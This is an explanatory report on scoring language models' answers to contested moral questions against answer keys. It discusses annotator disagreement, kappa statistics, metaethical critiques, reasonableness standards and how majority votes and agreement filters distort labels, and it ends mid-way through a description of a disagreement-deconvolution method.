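# Grading Model Answers Against Reference Responses on Contested Moral Questions

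## How reference grading works and when a moral question is contested

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to score and compare AI models. Most benchmarks have an answer key, which contains a reference response for each question. A grader compares the model's answer with the reference response, and the model's score is usually the share of questions on which the two match. Few people object in principle to grading arithmetic or chemistry this way. Researchers have also applied the method to moral questions, asking language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) whether an act is wrong or what a person in a difficult position ought to do. The answer key for these questions has to come from somebody's moral judgment.

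An answer key does little harm on moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. Other moral questions are contested, meaning that informed and reasonable people answer them differently because they weigh values differently. A key that allows only one answer to a contested question marks some of these people wrong. This puts the test's construct validity (the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures) in doubt, because a high score might reflect good moral judgment or only agreement with whoever supplied the answers.

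### From question to score

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) is a collection of 1,360 two-option dilemmas written by OpenAI's model GPT-4. In one, a parent can stay late at work to win a promotion or go home and keep a promise to help with childcare. Chiu and her co-authors supplied no answer key and describe the dilemmas as having "no definitive right answers". They used the models' choices to see which values each model favours, such as ambition or trust in the parent's case.

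The dilemma needs a reference answer before a model's response to it can be graded. Suppose a benchmark's makers put it to three annotators, people whose judgments of test items become labels. Two say the parent should go home and one says the parent should stay, so the makers store "go home" as the reference. A model then answers that the parent should stay, because the promotion would support the family for years. The grader finds that this doesn't match the reference and records a zero, as it would have for the annotator who said "stay". A model that matches the reference on 78 of 100 such items scores 78%.

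What the grader does depends on the form of the answer. In the simplest form, the reference is a gold label, a category such as "wrong" or "not wrong" that the dataset's makers treat as correct, and the model must choose from the same categories. The widely used ETHICS dataset has such labels. Our item would become a statement ("I stayed late at work although I had promised to look after the children"), and a line of code would compare the model's label with the stored one.

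In a multiple-choice test, the model picks between written-out actions, and the grader's main difficulty is finding the choice in the reply. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of moral verdicts, describes a typical solution. A program looks for the first appearance of "Option A" or "Option B". If it finds neither, a small language model classifies the reply as "A", "B" or "Unclear", and the researchers drop the unclear cases, which made up less than 2%. The first-appearance rule would count a reply that began by rejecting Option A as choosing it, but the study's prompts required a fixed answer format, which makes such replies unlikely.

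Free-text answers are now often graded by an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) sets out the standard protocol for factual questions. The judge receives the question *q*, the reference *r* and the candidate answer *c*, and returns a verdict *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*). It must decide whether *c* is correct according to *r*, regardless of how the judge model would have answered. The instructions can be strict. Under one grader prompt in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the judge accepts a short answer "only if semantically equivalent without requiring extra assumptions". AI judges have biases, but on non-moral questions they can match answers to a key about as a person would. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the judge agreed with one human rater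 on 90.2% of 235 sampled responses and with another on 86.0%.

That reliability applies only to matching answers against the reference, and even matching is harder to do reliably for moral advice. Suppose the reference answer is that the parent should go home because the promise comes first, and the model's answer is to call the other parent, explain what is at stake and ask to move the promise to tomorrow. A strict grader would fail the model's answer because it is not equivalent to the reference, though many people would think it the best answer.

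*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) was an attempt to loosen the format. It has 10,000 Chinese-language dilemmas, each with four stored actions and about 13 stored reasons per action. The model answers freely, two AI judges match the answer to every stored action that fits, and the score for each matched action is the percentage of its stored reasons that the answer covers. The test still has a single preferred answer, because annotators also picked the one action per dilemma that best fits "universal values", and that action has a weight of 1.5 in the average. An answer that covers 60% of the reasons for the preferred action and 40% for another therefore scores 52 instead of 50. If the answer matches only one action, the weight cancels out and the preferred action earns no bonus. This helps explain why varying the weight from 1.1 to 1.9 changed no model's average by more than 0.9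 points and left the ranking unchanged.

The four stored actions constrain the result more than the weight does. Hao and colleagues examined 100 replies that matched none of the four actions. Sixty-two referred the dilemma to formal channels such as the police or the courts, and the rest offered principles without usable steps. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one, departs further from the answer key. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) treats rubric scoring separately from tests against "putative ground-truth labels".

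### Where references come from

In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of moral tests for language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar report that crowd workers and experts supply many of the references. Some researchers instead take verdicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a personal conflict and members vote on who was in the wrong. A growing number ask an AI model for the judgments.

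Experts have more training than a forum crowd, but they also disagree, and a benchmark's makers must decide how to handle that. *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes multiple-choice questions on medical ethics built from 350 textbooks. Two experts reviewed each of roughly 2,500 draft questions, which led to 393 revisions and 318 deletions. The published totals do not distinguish between deleting badly written questions, which improves a test, and deleting questions on which competent doctors disagree, which makes the subject look more settled than it is. However, the benchmark also has a separate set of clinical dilemmas with several valid options, which are graded by rubric.

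A written code can also serve as the standard. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) rates simulated counselling replies from 1 to 5 on each of five principles in the American Psychological Association's ethics code. Benchmark designers then choose a code instead of annotators, and principles within that code can still conflict in a particular case. *MedConstBench* (2026), another medical-ethics benchmark, therefore varies the "constitution", a written statement of principles, from test to test.

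When several people have judged an item, the makers have to reduce their answers to one. They can send disputes to a panel, as Hong and colleagues did, or take a vote. A majority label is a gold label that records the answer most annotators gave. With three annotators and two options there is always a majority, but the label is the same whether the vote was three to nil or two to one.

### Why annotators disagree

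Some of the disagreement that a vote hides is error. An annotator might misread the childcare dilemma or click the wrong box, and would change the answer on a second look. Adding annotators helps with these errors because careless mistakes tend to cancel out.

Unclear wording and missing facts cause a different kind of disagreement. If one annotator imagines a grandmother already at home with the children and another imagines that nobody is there, they are in effect answering different questions. The remedy is to rewrite the item.

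Now suppose that two annotators have read carefully and picture the same evening in the same detail. One still says "go home", because a promise to a partner should not give way to a career. The other says "stay", because the children will gain more from the promotion than they lose tonight. Neither has made an error the other could point out, and further facts about the evening need not change either answer. A bigger panel would only measure more exactly how common each weighting is. This report therefore calls a question contested only when the disagreement comes from a difference in values. Error and ambiguity are defects in the labelling that the annotators themselves would agree to correct.

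Reasonable disagreement is disagreement that remains among people who reason carefully and in good faith. Somebody who gave the children's safety no weight at all would fall outside it. Deciding exactly which differences in values qualify requires a moral judgment.

Nearly everyone agrees on the questions at the other end of the range. Chiu and her co-authors contrast their dilemmas with the clear-cut items in earlier datasets, such as that breaking a building is wrong, or that breaking one to save a child is acceptable. Someone who disagrees with these has most likely misread them, so a gold label works much as it does in arithmetic. But a person auditing a dataset can't tell from a two-to-one vote whether the split came from an annotator's mistake, vague wording or a difference in values.

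### Measuring agreement

The usual statistic for agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa. Raw percentages flatter annotators, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa removes that share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two annotators each say "wrong" half the time and agree on 66% of items. By chance, both would say "wrong" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and both "not wrong" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32. If each annotator instead said "wrong" 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, and the same 66% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero.

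Agreement among real annotators of DailyDilemmas items almost exactly matches the first of these values. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) adapted 100 of the dilemmas to study demographic bias. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. Three annotators chose an action for each dilemma, chose again after reading a bad consequence of each option, and said which option was better for a particular person in the story, in this case the friend. The majority vote decided the answer in every column. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two annotators.

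| Question put to the annotators | Raw agreement, by pair | Cohen's kappa, by pair | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action to take, from the dilemma alone | 65–68% | 0.30–0.36 | 0.32 | 49 of 100 |
| Which action to take, after reading consequences | 66–69% | 0.33–0.38 | 0.36 | 52 of 100 |
| Which action is better for the person described | 94–98% | 0.88–0.96 | 0.92 | 94 of 100 |

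The last column follows from the raw agreement figures because, with two options, a unanimous item yields three agreeing pairs of annotators and a split item yields one. On the first question, 51 of the 100 majority labels come from two-to-one votes.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the low agreement, since the same three people were nearly unanimous about who stood to gain in the same 100 stories. Missing information about outcomes does not explain much either, because reading the consequences raised Fleiss' kappa only from 0.32 to 0.36. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the moral ambiguity of the items, which seems the most likely explanation. This is not proven, because the annotators saw only one consequence per option, they may have stuck to their first answer when they chose again, and three people are a small sample of moral opinion. Fourteen models were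 nonetheless scored against these votes, and they matched the first vote on 62% to 88% of items.

### How common the practice is

The best count of how often researchers grade this way comes from a survey by Snoswell and colleagues, two moral philosophers and a computer scientist, published at a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Between March and July 2025, they searched scholarly databases by keyword and used two AI search tools. Two team members, with help from chatbots, screened the results for empirical tests of language models' moral competence from 2020 onwards, and the whole team discussed disagreements. They checked the full texts by hand, then followed citations forwards and backwards from each paper until, after six rounds, they found nothing new. This left 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024.

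Of the 69 papers, 52 compared models' judgments with some reference standard. Only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds whether or not they matched a particular answer. A paper could count in both groups. Even 10 may be too high, since Snoswell and colleagues write later in the same paper that testing whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range is "still untouched".

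Many of the 52 papers used items with an obvious answer rather than contested questions. But 30 of the 69 papers built their scenarios around conflicting values, and since 52 and 30 add up to 13 more than 69, at least 13 papers must belong to both groups. The count stops in mid-2025. According to the survey, the field doubles about every 14 months, and at that rate much of the current work came later, including several of the looser formats described above.

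## Philosophical arguments about correct answers to moral questions

An arithmetic answer key has authority because anyone can check it by redoing the sums. Some philosophers have concluded that nothing could give an answer key for moral questions the same authority.

The most sweeping case comes from Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. In steps, their main argument is roughly this:

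1. A benchmark measures how well a model does a task only if there is a ground truth, a set of correct answers with which to compare the model's answers.
2. An ethics benchmark therefore presupposes that there are moral facts and that its makers can find out what they are.
3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts, so the makers may not simply assume them.
4. The data that makers actually use record what certain people said about certain cases.
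5. A high score therefore shows agreement with those people, and anyone who calls it a measure of ethics is claiming more than the data support.

Their main example for step 4 is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whether a driverless car in an unavoidable crash should spare passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. Suppose a carmaker scores its software by how often it agrees with the average response, then uses a high score to advertise the car as more ethical than a rival's. The data cannot support that claim, because they contain only what players said they would want. Carmakers also have a commercial interest in which standard is adopted, since buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, whether or not that is the right choice.

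LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that scoring answers to moral dilemmas is a category mistake, because dilemmas have no right answer "by design". Philosophers use dilemmas to show where moral theories disagree. Some utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead of five, and would also push a man off a footbridge to stop it. A follower of Kant would refuse to push him, because that treats a person as a mere means. LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion seems too hasty, since a case can be hard on purpose and still have a right answer, and the utilitarian thinks the footbridge case has one. Still, a benchmark's makers can't grade answers to the footbridge case without siding with one theory against another.

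### Does the argument depend on there being no moral facts?

Steps 1 to 5 limit what researchers may claim. LaCroix and Luccioni argue for the stronger conclusion that an ethics benchmark is impossible, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are none, a benchmark has nothing to measure. If there are, current methods will still fail, because the world contains far more situations than any dataset can. Failure in an unfamiliar situation is also more serious for a healthcare robot, which can hurt someone, than for a chess program, which can only lose a game.

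The appeal to unfamiliar situations is weak. Such situations are a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of safety, but tests of driving and medical diagnosis have the same problem, and few people would conclude that those scores measure nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about moral facts. How strongly that claim supports it depends on one's position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true.

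Moral realists hold that moral claims describe facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, the childcare dilemma from the previous section has a correct answer, which might be that either choice is permissible. But realism does not provide a method for finding that answer. Two annotators who still disagree after reading the dilemma carefully cannot settle the matter by redoing a calculation, as they could with an arithmetic problem. A realist who wants a benchmark must still show that its makers can discover the moral facts.

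According to moral relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some community. LaCroix and Luccioni touch on this family of views only in passing, and they concede that researchers could perhaps benchmark social conventions. So relativism does not make moral benchmarks impossible. It obliges their makers to say whose standards they use. (A poll might still get those standards wrong, because members of a community can misapply their own rules, as players of a game sometimes do.)

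Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims purport to state facts, but they think no such facts exist, so every claim of the form "this is wrong" is false. Non-cognitivists think moral claims can't be true or false because they express attitudes, somewhat as a cheer or a groan does. On either view, a gold label of "wrong" records no objective fact, whether the act is torturing a child for fun or missing an evening of childcare. These theories count equally against every moral answer key, so they can't explain why a key seems harmless on easy questions and doubtful on contested ones.

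LaCroix and Luccioni come close to a better explanation when they answer an objection. The objection is that engineers can build a system that correctly tells unicorns from horses and zebras in pictures, even though unicorns don't exist, so moral benchmarks should be able to work the same way. They reply that the pictures are real, and that people can have accurate data about fictional things when they more or less agree on them, as they do on what counts as a unicorn. They add that researchers who build ethics benchmarks think they are measuring something more objective than a convention.

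If agreement is enough to justify an answer key for questions about unicorns, as this reply holds, then even an error theorist can accept a key for moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, as a record of a shared practice. Realists and error theorists can both accept that contested questions lack such agreement and any accepted procedure for reaching it. The remaining argument therefore does not depend on whether moral facts exist, only on the lack of an agreed way to find them. It applies only to contested questions and does not show that all moral benchmarks are impossible.

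LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers stop asking how ethical a system is and ask how closely it matches a set of values, stating what the values are and whose. They say values are "unambiguously relative", so researchers always have to specify whose they mean. A model that scored 78% on the childcare benchmark would then be described as matching the majority of three particular annotators on 78 of 100 items. That description is accurate, and it would have made the carmaker's advertisement less persuasive. But it doesn't settle whether the values are good ones to follow, which a hospital choosing an advice system would need to know. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody has to address that question, and complain that AI researchers neglect it in favour of technical problems.

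### From "most people judge it wrong" to "it is wrong"

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) attack one argument that could fill the gap, which is that enough people's judgments, taken together, are a good guide to what is right. Their target was Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' judgments to give a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in.

Talat and colleagues contrast moral judgment with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a single weight that scales could confirm. They argue that morality has no single answer that anyone can check in this way, and that the average opinion can be badly wrong. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe.

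A survey can establish that most people judge X wrong, but this doesn't by itself show that X is wrong. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who noticed that writers slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. To infer wrongness from a survey, a benchmark's makers need an extra premise, for example that whatever most people judge wrong is wrong. That premise is hard to believe, because it implies that the first opponents of slavery were mistaken until they had persuaded a majority.

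A weaker and more plausible premise is that a widely shared judgment is some evidence of what is right. People rely on something like it whenever they ask several friends for advice. But crowds guess weights well when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel out. On slavery, whole societies made the same error for centuries. When people share a prejudice, surveying more of them measures it more precisely but does not correct it.

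Delphi's makers answered this kind of criticism by describing their work as "descriptive ethics", an attempt to capture how people judge everyday actions, not to state moral truths. Talat and colleagues respond that a system that tells a user an action is bad is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. They add that conflicting judgments are part of the findings in a description of public opinion, but a system that must return one verdict has to remove the conflict.

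This answer works as an objection to a system that issues verdicts, but not to every prediction of moral opinion, since someone who forecasts that 70% of Americans would disapprove of an act isn't disapproving of it. Whether the objection applies to a benchmark therefore depends largely on how its makers word the result. Reporting that a model "matched the majority label on 78 of 100 items" is a description, but reporting that it "answered 78% correctly" is a moral judgment. So is using the same number to rank models on a leaderboard as more or less ethical.

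Talat and colleagues also object that averaging leaves no room for argument. Moral views change because people dissent from accepted norms and debate them, so they consider the right to contest a judgment essential. An annotator outvoted two to one has no such right. The label does not record that annotator's reasons, and the answer key keeps the majority opinion from the year the labels were collected until someone revises it.

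### Why disagreement need not be a mistake

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people who all reason conscientiously can still disagree about fundamental questions. He listed six causes of such disagreement, which he called the "burdens of judgment". His is the best-known argument against a response that defenders of answer keys could give, that one side in a moral disagreement has simply reasoned badly and better annotators would converge.

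Most of Rawls's burdens of judgment are easy to find in the childcare dilemma. The evidence is complicated, since nobody knows how much a promotion would help the family. People can agree on which considerations matter and still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, so it may be unclear whether a casual "I'll be back by six" was a promise. Experience also shapes how people weigh things, and an annotator who grew up poor may see the promotion differently from one whose father was never home. A duty to one's partner and the long-term welfare of one's children are different kinds of considerations on opposite sides, which makes an overall assessment hard. The remaining burden concerns whole societies, whose institutions can't make room for every worthwhile value, so people must choose which values to favor.

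None of these causes is a mistake in reasoning. Rawls distinguishes them from prejudice, self-interest and wilful blindness, which also cause much disagreement, though nobody has to treat that disagreement as reasonable.

Rawls did not conclude that there is no truth in such matters, or that people should lose confidence in their own convictions. His account therefore fits the narrower version of LaCroix and Luccioni's argument, which is about method rather than moral facts. Snoswell and colleagues make a stronger claim than Rawls when they write that there is often no single correct moral answer where reasonable people disagree. Such an answer may exist even if careful people have no shared way to identify it. This makes little difference for grading, because a benchmark's makers can't put an answer in the key just because a correct one might exist.

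Rawls was asking what political arrangements citizens with different religions and philosophies could justify to one another. His explanation of why people disagree applies fairly easily to test items, but his conclusions about state power do not carry over, because a benchmark doesn't coerce anyone. A rule for grading therefore needs a separate argument.

### Why some references have to stay

A grader should still reject some answers. If a model advised the parent to leave a two-year-old alone in the flat and go to the meeting, people who disagree about the promotion would all reject that advice. A test that passes every answer gives every model the same score, so it can't be used to distinguish careful advisers from cruel ones.

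Critics of answer keys also rely on judgments of this sort. To show that a majority can be wrong, Talat and colleagues cite anti-Roma prejudice, which they treat as mistaken however many people share it. They say openly that this is their own belief. A benchmark's makers can be just as open about their own judgments, listing the answers that fail and leaving open which of the others is best. They would still have to defend the list, but that is much easier than defending a single right answer to the childcare dilemma.

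### Reasonableness as the standard

Seth Lazar, one of the philosophers who worked on the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, has proposed a standard for judging the answers that remain. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) starts from a premise inspired by Rawls, that liberal democracies presuppose considerable pluralism about deep moral questions. Lazar and his colleagues therefore ask whether a model's response is reasonable, meaning both well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. In a single case, good reasoning means noticing the morally relevant features, connecting them with reasons and combining the reasons into a cogent argument for a sensible conclusion. Across cases, Lazar looks for answers that stay the same when nothing relevant has changed and that make sense together when something has.

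Under this standard, a reply that recommended going home, staying, or calling the other parent to renegotiate could pass. But a reply that recommended staying without mentioning the promise would do badly.

Somebody still has to decide which answers fall within the range. "Socially acceptable" describes what a society accepts, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains. Where most people are prejudiced against Roma, a prejudiced answer may well be socially acceptable, and only the demand for good reasoning could exclude it. Because Lazar requires both conditions, the range could also have excluded early abolitionists, however well they reasoned, since many of their neighbours found their view unacceptable. Rawls avoids this by tying reasonableness to how people reason and deal with one another, not to what is popular. But anyone who sets the range his way is making a moral judgment and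 can't present it as a report of social fact.

*NoRA* (Li, Ma et al., 2026), a benchmark paper co-authored by Lazar, shows how to draw the range in practice. For each of 190 short first-person video clips, annotators listed the reasonable next actions, 3.3 on average, with the visible facts and reasons supporting each one. Two people independently annotated 20 of the clips. Their agreement was 0.81 on the candidate actions and 0.61 on the single action to choose. This suggests that people can agree on a range more easily than on a single action, although the sample is small, the annotators worked from the same instructions, and agreement between two lists is not quite the same measure as agreement on one choice.

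Li and colleagues score a model by comparing its output with the stored annotations, so a model that proposes a sensible action no annotator listed tends to lose marks. Reasons also affect the score less than one might expect. In one check, they kept the annotators' actions and facts but replaced the reasons with wrong ones, and the result still scored 0.83 out of 1.

Another drawback of accepting a range of answers is that when both options in a two-option dilemma are acceptable, every verdict passes, so the score depends entirely on how well graders can judge reasoning.

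Even so, a range is easier to defend than a single answer, because its makers have to justify only what they exclude. People will still disagree about the boundary, and at some point someone has to settle it. The 2026 paper *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes this point about public evaluation standards in general, and treats settling them legitimately as a task for collective and democratic methods. A benchmark's makers could partly achieve this by publishing the range, saying who drew it and letting people challenge it.

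### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Requiring good reasoning also addresses a weakness of verdicts that exists even when people agree on the answer. A model can give an acceptable answer without having responded to anything that makes it acceptable. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026 by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, addresses this problem. Joshua May, a co-author, explained its central distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of it.

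Matching a gold label is evidence only of performance. The model may have seen the question and its answer in training, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They propose testing models on many versions of new questions that the models cannot have seen. Some changes between versions should affect the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should make no difference. The wording and format should vary too, because researchers have found models that give opposite answers to the same question when its format changes from multiple choice to a brief open reply.

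This method suits contested questions because the grader doesn't need to know whether the parent should stay at work. The grader only needs to check that the model's answer takes into account one of the children falling ill, but not the colour of the office carpet. Deciding which details are relevant is still a moral judgment, but people on opposite sides of a dilemma can often agree on it.

Haas and colleagues offer less help with questions whose acceptable answers differ between cultures. According to UAB Reporter, they think the world may need a global initiative to develop culturally specific evaluations. Those would help where cultures differ, but not with the childcare dilemma, which could divide a married couple. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes pluralism as a problem with the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead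 of one stable standpoint. So when a model answers differently in two countries, a tester can't tell from its verdicts alone whether it is adapting as it should or has no settled view.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to measure competence without any moral reference. They put nine leading models in charge of three simulated jobs and tested four conditions. A model's choices should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should not switch back and forth as the stakes rise. The model should also make the same choice in repeated runs, and should not reject an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits. No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording a scenario changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, which is strong evidence that we can learn little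 about a model from its verdict on a single wording.

Coherence is not enough, however. In one of the jobs, a support agent deals with a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade as too expensive, and the price rises step by step to half the customer's monthly pension. An agent that recommended the upgrade at every price and in every wording, and changed course only when everyone involved agreed that it should, would satisfy all four conditions. To give that agent a failing grade, a grader must judge how much a company may charge a confused pensioner. Libert and colleagues accept this limit, since they offer coherence as a minimum and not as a moral target.

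## What a score against the majority label measures

A benchmark's makers can avoid many of the philosophical objections by saying only that a score shows agreement with people. On contested questions, however, a model can match the majority label on every test item and still disagree with a large share of the population.

Suppose the childcare dilemma is written as a statement ("I stayed late at work although I had promised to look after the children"), and 60% of a population call this wrong while 40% call it not wrong. Suppose also that the makers could poll everyone, and that they store "wrong" as the gold label. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time.

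Two randomly chosen people agree even less often. Both say "wrong" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and both say "not wrong" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they agree 52% of the time. On a test of such questions, Cohen's kappa between two annotators would be close to zero.

A model that always said "wrong" would score 100% but agree with only 60% of this population, the most possible for a model that has to pick one answer. A model that always said "not wrong" would agree with 40% and score 0%, so a 20-point difference in agreement becomes a 100-point difference in score. If 95% of people called the act wrong, the two models would agree with 95% and 5% of them, and scores of 100% and 0% would be a fair summary.

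### What small panels do

In practice nobody polls the population. Suppose the makers ask five randomly chosen annotators and store the majority answer. The minority answer, "not wrong", wins if three, four or five of them give it:

- three of five: 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 23.0%
- four of five: 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 7.7%
- five of five: 0.4⁵ = 1.0%

The total is about 32%, which is the share of labels on such questions that would match the population's minority answer. With three annotators the share is 35%. It falls slowly as the panel grows, to 25% with 11 annotators, 15% with 25, and 2% with about a hundred.

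A model that always gives the population's majority answer would therefore score about 68% on these questions. A model that had seen the answer key in training could score 100% by reproducing every label, including those where the panel's majority differed by chance from the population's. But it would agree with a newly chosen person only 54% of the time (0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.4), while the first model would agree 60% of the time despite its lower score.

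Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, estimated the size of this effect in real moral data. For each of the 10,000 pairs of everyday actions in their dataset, five annotators said which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five said it was less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. They imagined an "oracle" that knows what share of people would give each answer but not how a particular panel voted. They estimated the range of population splits that could plausibly have produced each panel's votes, then averaged the oracle's score over that range.

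The oracle's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each possible answer equal weight, was about 0.85 out of 1. The best model reached 0.78. Only about 6 of the 22 points between that model and a perfect score were available to a model that knew public opinion exactly. On the dataset's longer Reddit stories, which have five possible verdicts, the oracle scored about 0.71.

### What agreement filters do

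Because a majority can be narrow, many dataset makers discard questions on which annotators disagree. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did this for the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For its commonsense morality section, five crowd workers relabelled each short scenario, and the researchers kept only the scenarios on which at least four agreed.

The Moral Scenarios questions in MMLU, a widely used test of 57 subjects, also passed through this filter, because *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) drew them from ETHICS. Each question presents two scenarios and asks in which the narrator does something clearly wrong. In a sample question, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other.

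A 60/40 question passes the filter if at least four of the five annotators give the same answer. At least four give the majority answer with probability 25.9% + 7.8% = 33.7%, and at least four give the minority answer with probability 7.7% + 1.0% = 8.7%. The filter therefore keeps about 42% of such questions, and about 21% of those (8.7 / 42.4) carry the minority answer. That is better than the 32% without the filter, but the remaining labels look like near-consensus. The table repeats the calculation for other splits.

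| Split in the population | Majority of five gives the minority answer | Filter keeps the question | Share of kept questions with the minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| 70/30 | 16% | 56% | 6% |
| 80/20 | 6% | 74% | 0.9% |
| 90/10 | 0.9% | 92% | under 0.1% |
| 95/5 | 0.1% | 98% | under 0.01% |

How much harm this does depends on what share of the candidate questions are contested. Suppose 10% of them split people 60/40 and the rest 95/5. After filtering, the 60/40 questions make up just under 5% of the test, and fewer than 1% of all labels are minority answers. If half the candidates split people 60/40, those questions make up 30% of the test after filtering, and about 6% of all labels are minority answers.

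ETHICS is probably closer to the milder case. It asked workers to write one scenario that was clearly wrong and another that was not, and it avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Ten annotators in India also relabeled each short test scenario, and their majority matched the stored label 93.9% of the time. On 60/40 questions that had passed the filter, the majority of a second panel of ten from the same population would match the label only about 64% of the time. So if the Indian annotators were divided in the same way, such questions could make up at most about a sixth of the set, even if they caused every mismatch.

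Bad labels distort scores more in MMLU's format because a model has to classify both scenarios correctly to get the point. If both were 60/40 questions that had passed the filter, the key would have a 37% chance of being wrong about the majority view on at least one of them.

More votes make a filter much more reliable. ETHICS also has longer scenarios from Reddit, limited to posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. With 100 independent votes, a question that splits people 60/40 would almost never pass. But Reddit votes are not independent, because users can read other people's comments before giving a verdict, and the count included upvotes on other people's comments.

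### What agreement filters remove

The filter lets some contested questions through, but it still removes 58% of the 60/40 questions and only 2% of the 95/5 ones. A stricter filter that required all five annotators to agree would remove 91% of the 60/40 questions and 23% of the 95/5 ones, though only 12% of the surviving 60/40 questions would carry the minority answer.

This does no harm if the aim is to test whether a model knows what nearly everyone thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the ETHICS examples are not ambiguous dilemmas. They also set aside about 1,000 Reddit posts that split opinion evenly, without gold labels, to test whether models could recognise disagreement. In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and several of the same colleagues drew a broader conclusion, writing that high performance on the Moral Scenarios and law questions is "crucial" for aligning future systems with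 human values. Perhaps it is, since a model should recognise that speeding through the suburbs is wrong. But a model could answer every Moral Scenarios question correctly and still handle contested questions badly, because the MMLU team tried to remove those questions from the test.

People ask models for advice on all kinds of moral questions, including ones on which annotators tend to split, such as whether to move a parent into a care home.

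### Separating stable opinion from error

The example so far assumes that the 40% really hold the minority view, but some of them might have clicked the wrong button or might answer differently tomorrow. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues devised a way to remove such answers before measuring how far a model agrees with people. They wanted to know why classifiers that detect toxic online comments do well on tests yet annoy many users.

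Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten annotators. The usual score for this task is ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best published model scored 0.95.

Gordon and his co-authors define a person's primary label as the answer the person would give most often if asked to judge the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers.

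1. *Measure how often people contradict themselves.* The dataset contains 100,696 annotations in which someone rated the same comment again. Let *f* be the probability that an answer differs from the person's primary label. Two answers contradict each other when exactly one of them is such a "flip", so the rate of self-contradiction is *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2. Among comments with a split of roughly 60/40, *r* was 29.1%, which makes *f* about 17.6%.
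2. *Remove the flips from the votes.* If a share *s* of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the share of "toxic" votes will be *p* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*f*. Rearranged, this is *s* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*). For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, *s* = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%.
3. *Score the classifier against individuals.* For each comment, draw ten labels from the estimated distribution of primary labels and treat each one as a correct answer.

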